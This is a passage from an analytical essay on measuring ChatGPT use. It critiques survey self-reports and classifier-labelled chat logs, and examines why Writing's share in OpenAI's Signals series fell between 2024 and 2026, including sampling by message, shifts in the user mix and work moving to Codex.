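The survey's 0.1% for editing is also a poor estimate of how much people use AI to edit, because only workers in occupations that list editing among their ten main tasks could tick it. A nurse or salesperson who used AI only to fix emails didn't see that option, and could tick only the task the emails served, or nothing. Among workers who do editing as a listed task, 45.1% use AI for it, so the low share reflects how few people saw the option.

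"Over-classify" therefore means assigning too many generic labels by O\*NET's standards, though "editing" may accurately describe what the user typed. Earlier waves of the same survey asked about basic activities, and writing was the most common use of AI at work, as in OpenAI's logs. Bick and colleagues suggest that a list of basic activities may suit chat data better than O\*NET's detailed tasks. OpenAI's 24 topics are already close to such a list.

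Self-report has other weaknesses:

- Respondents may not notice AI that is built into other software, such as automatic writing suggestions. The paper treats its adoption rates as lower bounds for this reason.
- A worker who uses AI for a task twice a week counts the same as one who uses it all day, and people can disagree about what counts as regular use.
- Workers may be reluctant to admit to a use that their employer forbids. Only 10.4% of licensed practical and vocational nurses reported using AI at work, and privacy rules could discourage both the use and the admission.
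- Broad task titles are easy to tick. Almost anything a manager does could count as "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", the survey's largest category, so the survey may have catch-all categories of its own.

Task adoption rates correlate at about 0.75 between survey waves, which suggests that workers aren't answering at random. But this doesn't establish that they describe their use correctly, because a misunderstanding they share would recur in every wave.

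Some of the detailed results look doubtful. In the survey, 60.7% of construction equipment operators and 49.0% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers reported using AI. Bick and colleagues suggest that some of the occupations with surprisingly high adoption give workers a lot of autonomy. For the oddest cases, chance is at least as plausible an explanation, because the analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents. At that sample size, a 60% share has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, even before allowing for careless answers.

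### From activities to occupations

Mislabelled activities cause more trouble when researchers use them to estimate which occupations use AI. If researchers credit all the editing in the ChatGPT data to occupations that list editing as a task, 2.4% of workers appear to account for 15.1% of use. This method counts the emails of nurses and salespeople as the work of editors. Bick and colleagues warn that such shares, calculated from chat logs, are likely to be inaccurate, although several studies of AI and employment have used them. Researchers who take up OpenAI's invitation to match the October data with other economic indicators could make the same mistake.

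One remedy is to set the generic activities aside. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI report, separated them from activities specific to an occupation. The team used a sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages and removed activities such as writing emails and scheduling meetings (Axios, *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows*, 2026). The report found that 43.5% of the occupation-specific messages concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation. Those messages made up 16.8% of all work messages, so only about 39% of work messages were occupation-specific.

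Chin and Richmond interpret the 43.5% as a sign that AI may be broadening people's roles. That may be true, but removing emails doesn't correct cases like the economics professor's. If a classifier assigns the professor's request to a data analyst's task, it counts ordinary academic research as work from another occupation. The share of messages that cross occupational boundaries could therefore be too high, and a sample of messages labelled by the workers who sent them would show by how much.

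## OpenAI Signals: the categories as a running statistic

In February 2026 OpenAI began publishing Signals, a regular series that uses the 2025 study's labels. The first release covered 100,000 messages a month from July 2024 to December 2025. Version 3.0, released on 26 October 2026, covers a million messages a month and runs to September 2026.

The unit is still the message, but Signals samples messages directly, so a thread counts in proportion to its length. In February, OpenAI's methodology page nevertheless described the sample as 100,000 "conversations" a month. The 2025 abstract's confusion of messages with conversations has evidently carried over into the series.

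OpenAI Signals covers adults' messages on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that leaving out education accounts understates educational use. The files split messages by topic group, intent, work or non-work use, plan, country, US state, age and the typical gender of the user's first name. OpenAI assigns a gender only when the name belongs to one gender more than 95% of the time, and it warns that this is not self-identified gender.

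### The shares for September 2026

OpenAI's page shows these series as charts, with the numbers in downloadable spreadsheets. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 of them for the marketing news site PPC Land:

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
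| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical Help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |

Practical Guidance has been the largest group in every month since March 2025. The 4.6% for Technical Help includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, so the share for programming alone must be lower, though the 4.6% has circulated as the share for coding help. The exact programming share is unknown because the topic files give only the seven groups, not the 24 topics.

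The three groups missing from the table, Seeking Information, Self-Expression and Other/Unknown, together rose from 24.3% to 37.1%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, puts Seeking Information at about one message in five, level with Writing. That leaves roughly 16% for Self-Expression and Other/Unknown, compared with 9% in the 2025 study. Some of that difference may come from the sampling, since every message in a long, chatty thread now counts.

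### A smaller share of a larger total

Suppose users sent 1,000 messages in July 2024 and 3,000 in September 2026. At the published shares, Writing would grow from 341 messages to 642, nearly doubling even though its share fell by more than a third.

The number of Writing messages rises if the total grows by more than a factor of 34.1 / 21.4, or about 1.6. For Technical Help the factor is 13.5 / 4.6, or about 2.9. Signals contains shares and rankings but no totals, so the files alone don't show whether either number rose. Traffic in June 2025 was nearly six times that of a year earlier. If it hasn't fallen since, people now send more than three times as many Writing messages as in mid-2024, and about twice as many Technical Help messages.

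People have almost certainly not stopped using ChatGPT to write. New users, changed habits, new product features or a changed classifier could each explain why writing's share fell as other uses grew faster.

### New users

New users can lower Writing's share even if existing users don't change what they do. If existing users send 100 messages, 34 of them Writing, and new users send another 100, 9 of them Writing, the combined share is 43 in 200, or 21.5%.

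ChatGPT's users have changed a good deal since 2024, but the published splits show that the shift toward users with feminine names can't fully explain the fall in Writing's share of messages. The share of messages from these users rose by 9.6 percentage points. Even if people with masculine names sent only Writing messages and people with feminine names sent none, that shift would lower Writing's share by 9.6 points, less than the 12.7 points it fell.

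Age can be tested more carefully. OpenAI publishes the share of each topic group's messages that comes from each age group, which is the reverse of what one needs here, but Bayes' rule turns it round:

$$P(\text{Writing} \mid \text{age}) = \frac{P(\text{age} \mid \text{Writing})\;P(\text{Writing})}{P(\text{age})}$$

If users aged 18 to 24 sent 25% of Writing messages in September 2026 (an invented figure), then Writing would be 0.25 × 0.214 / 0.306, or 17.5%, of what they send. Call this rate $r_a$ for age group $a$, and let $p_a$ be the group's share of all messages. The change in Writing's share between two months then splits exactly into two parts:

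$$\Delta S = \sum_a \bar r_a\,\Delta p_a + \sum_a \bar p_a\,\Delta r_a$$

Bars mark averages of the two months. The first sum is the effect of the change in age mix, and the second is the change within age groups. Both can be calculated in a spreadsheet.

The second sum still mixes long-standing users with new users of the same age, because the files aren't split by sign-up date. The 2025 study had sign-up dates, and it traced most of the growth in non-work use to changes within groups of users who had joined at the same time. This makes it unlikely that newcomers account for most of the shift since then.

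### Changed habits

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows a sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks.

The first number is decent evidence that habits change. The second is weaker than it looks because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can't go down. Someone who asks for a recipe every day and something new once a month will seem to broaden their use even if their habits never change. The analysis also uses a classifier with 53 categories instead of the 24 topics, so it can't show which shares in Signals these users changed.

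### New features

Multimedia gained 6.8 percentage points, and the obvious reason is that ChatGPT became able to make better images. If those requests came on top of everything else, the combined share of the other groups would have fallen from 98.0% of messages to 91.2%, with each group shrinking by the same proportion. Writing would have fallen from 34.1% to 31.7%, so extra images account for about 2.4 of the 12.7 points it lost.

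A better model can also reduce the number of Writing messages without people writing any less. If a user needed four messages to get a cover letter right in 2024 and now needs two, their Writing messages halve for the same number of letters. The number of conversations would stay the same. OpenAI doesn't publish conversation lengths by topic, so outsiders can't tell how much of Writing's fall comes from this effect. It could be a fair amount, because revision is a large part of the group.

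### A changed classifier

OpenAI writes in the version 3.0 documentation, quoted by Rijo, that the prompts are the ones from the 2025 study. Rijo counts 23 detailed labels, but the February prompt lists 24, perhaps because "other" and "unclear" count as one.

The same prompt can produce different labels when a different model applies it. In February OpenAI used GPT-5-mini. If OpenAI replaces that model, it would have to relabel the earlier months too, or the series will have a break that looks like a change in users' behaviour.

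The sampling has already caused a break of this sort. Signals puts non-work messages at 48.4% in July 2024, while the 2025 study put them at 53% a month earlier. Within Signals, the share then rose 19 points to 67.8% in September 2026. Comparing that figure with the study's 73% for June 2025 would wrongly suggest that personal use is declining.

The differences in topics are mostly in the direction we would expect from the new sampling. Technical Help starts higher in Signals than in the study (13.5% against nearly 12%), as we would expect if programming threads are long. Southern notes that Seeking Information rises less than in earlier data, which is consistent with quick factual questions tending to be asked on their own.

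Version 3.0 also restated earlier months when the sample grew from 300,000 messages to a million, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Restating the whole series is the right approach, and it lets outsiders test the figures by comparing versions. What people typed in July 2024 can't have changed since, so if two versions give different shares for that month, the difference must come from the method or from chance.

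### Work that moved to Codex

Technical Help has lost two-thirds of its share, and Codex is the natural suspect. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied how people use it alongside ChatGPT. They compared three populations in the 28 days before 11 June 2026:

| | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plans | under 1% | 16.5% |
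| Business and Enterprise plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The last column shows Codex's share of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT.

Some work that would once have appeared in ChatGPT's logs now happens in Codex, including drafting and data analysis as well as coding. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January, but it produced about 20% of their output by early April and about 75% within another month. Outside the company, the number of non-developers using Codex has grown faster than the number of developers.

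For Signals, though, only the first row matters, because the series never included the other two. Johnston and colleagues don't follow individual requests from one product to the other, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Let $c$ be the number of Codex requests for every ChatGPT message on individual plans, and count all of them as Technical Help. Adding them back would give a share of

$$\frac{0.046 + c}{1 + c}$$

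For the share to return to 13.5%, $c$ would have to be about 0.10. Codex produced about 0.2 tokens for each ChatGPT token, so an average Codex request would have to generate only about twice as much output as a ChatGPT message. Ten times as much seems more plausible, since agents can work for minutes or hours on one request, and that would make $c$ about 0.02 and the share 6.4%. The estimate combines token figures from June with message shares from September, and Codex was growing fast, so the true effect may be larger.

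The timing also counts against Codex as the main cause. In the 2025 study's data, Technical Help had already fallen to about 5% by mid-2025, and Codex had appeared only that April, as a limited command-line release. Programmers may have left for other companies' tools before then, or other uses may have grown faster than programming. Codex probably explains more of the change since then.

### One label for hours of work

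Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a shop's sales fell in spring and to write a report for the owner. The agent searches the web for local events, writes code to analyse the accounts, draws charts and drafts five pages. In Signals, this request would be one message with one label, and it would count as much as a one-word message such as "hola". Data Analysis seems the most likely label, though Writing or Seeking Information would arguably fit too.

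Johnston and colleagues also give each Codex request one primary category, but they tell the classifier to choose it by the outcome the user wants and ignore the tools the agent uses along the way. This rule makes sense. If the classifier labelled the agent's steps, it would count the shop owner's report as programming because the agent wrote code to make the charts. Like any single label, the primary category leaves the other activities uncounted.

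Counting messages gives short and long tasks equal weight, and a better label wouldn't fix that. If 99 messages each save a person five minutes and one agent request replaces an eight-hour day, the agent request is 1% of the messages but 49% of the work. To measure the size of requests, the Codex team had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each one. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. These estimates are a model's guesses from the text of the request, so the trend deserves more trust than the levels.

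The first request in a Codex thread is more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, because people start with the big task and then ask for adjustments. A rule that labels a thread by its last message, or by a random one, will often pick an adjustment. Labelling by the first message therefore looks better for agent sessions than it did for ordinary chats.

Signals excludes Codex but still includes agent use within ChatGPT. In the week before 11 June, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool, compared with 60.3% of Codex turns. Many of those ChatGPT turns were probably simple web searches. Johnston and colleagues expect message counts to become less informative as agents spread, and suggest tracking how difficult tasks are and how long they run.

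### What outsiders can check

OpenAI licenses the files for anyone to reuse, but they contain only final shares and rankings, not the underlying messages or labels, so outsiders can't verify a published share. They can calculate other figures from the published ones, such as Writing's share within an age group, and compare versions of the files. They can also run the prompts on public chats to see how a newer model labels them.

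Sampling error is small for the global figures. With a million messages, a share of 21.4% has a margin of error of about 0.08 percentage points. OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, with more noise for July to September 2026 than for earlier months. The noise is about the same size in small cells as in large ones, so it has little effect on the worldwide share for Writing but can distort the share for a rare topic in a small country. OpenAI leaves out cells with 100 or fewer weighted messages.

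Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the labels are right, and the validation OpenAI cites is still the one on WildChat. Using a million messages reduces the sampling error in the shares but does not correct labelling errors. If the classifier puts a tenth of Writing messages in other categories, it will misplace about the same share in a sample ten times the size.
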